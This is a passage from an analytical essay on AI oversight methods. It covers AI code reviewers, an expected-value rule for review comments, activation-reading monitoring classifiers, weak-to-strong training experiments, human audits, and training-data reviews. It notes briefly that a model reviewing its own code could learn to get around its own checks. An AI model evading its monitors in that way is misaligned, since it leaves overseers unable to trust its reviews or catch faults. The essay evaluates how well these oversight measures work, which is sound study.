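However, the reviewer relies on checking being easier than producing, so its success isn't evidence for methods that work without that advantage. Trębacz and colleagues argue that finding a fault in a code change usually takes much less computation than writing the change. They tested the reviewer on faults that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. It caught a large share of them on a small computing budget, although its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by humans. The test could not count faults that people had never noticed.

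Trębacz and colleagues also accept that the reviewer will miss some faults, because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want it to make the comments with the highest value on this measure:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer's comment has a 30% chance of being right, in which case it would save an hour. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15 minutes. The expected value is (0.3 × 60) − 10 − (0.7 × 15) = −2.5 minutes, so the reviewer should withhold the comment. That is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but a safety check would need to give much more weight to a missed fault.

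At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, which gives the writer and the reviewer an obvious shared cause of failure. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether the advantage in checking persists as writing and reviewing both improve, or whether the model is learning to get around its own checks. Instead they compare how engineers respond to the reviewer's comments. Engineers changed the code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on human-written changes. They also report that fewer accepted changes later need bug fixes, which is better evidence about missed faults because it includes some found only afterwards.

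Developers also regularly use evidence from inside their models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that read activations. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, states that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. Anthropic has also used model organisms to test its arguments that its models are aligned, though less extensively than it intended.

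Training without an advantage in checking has achieved less. Anthropic's assistant trained without human labels and its trial of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 were both experiments. In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The weaker model tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the released model. It is encouraging that a weaker model could improve a stronger one, but the scores reflect only failures that Anthropic's tests detect.

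Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and have the people responsible explain them without AI help. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop. An audit might reveal that nobody had read the code, but it wouldn't uncover a model's latent knowledge, because people wouldn't be expected to explain the model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour.

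Anthropic's roadmap also describes a review of a representative sample of its training data and rewards against its published principles for Claude. The review found no problems that existing processes weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also flagged nothing. The training data may well have been sound, but the results would have been the same if the review and the existing processes had missed the same problems. Planting known errors in the sample would be one way to check whether the review can catch them.
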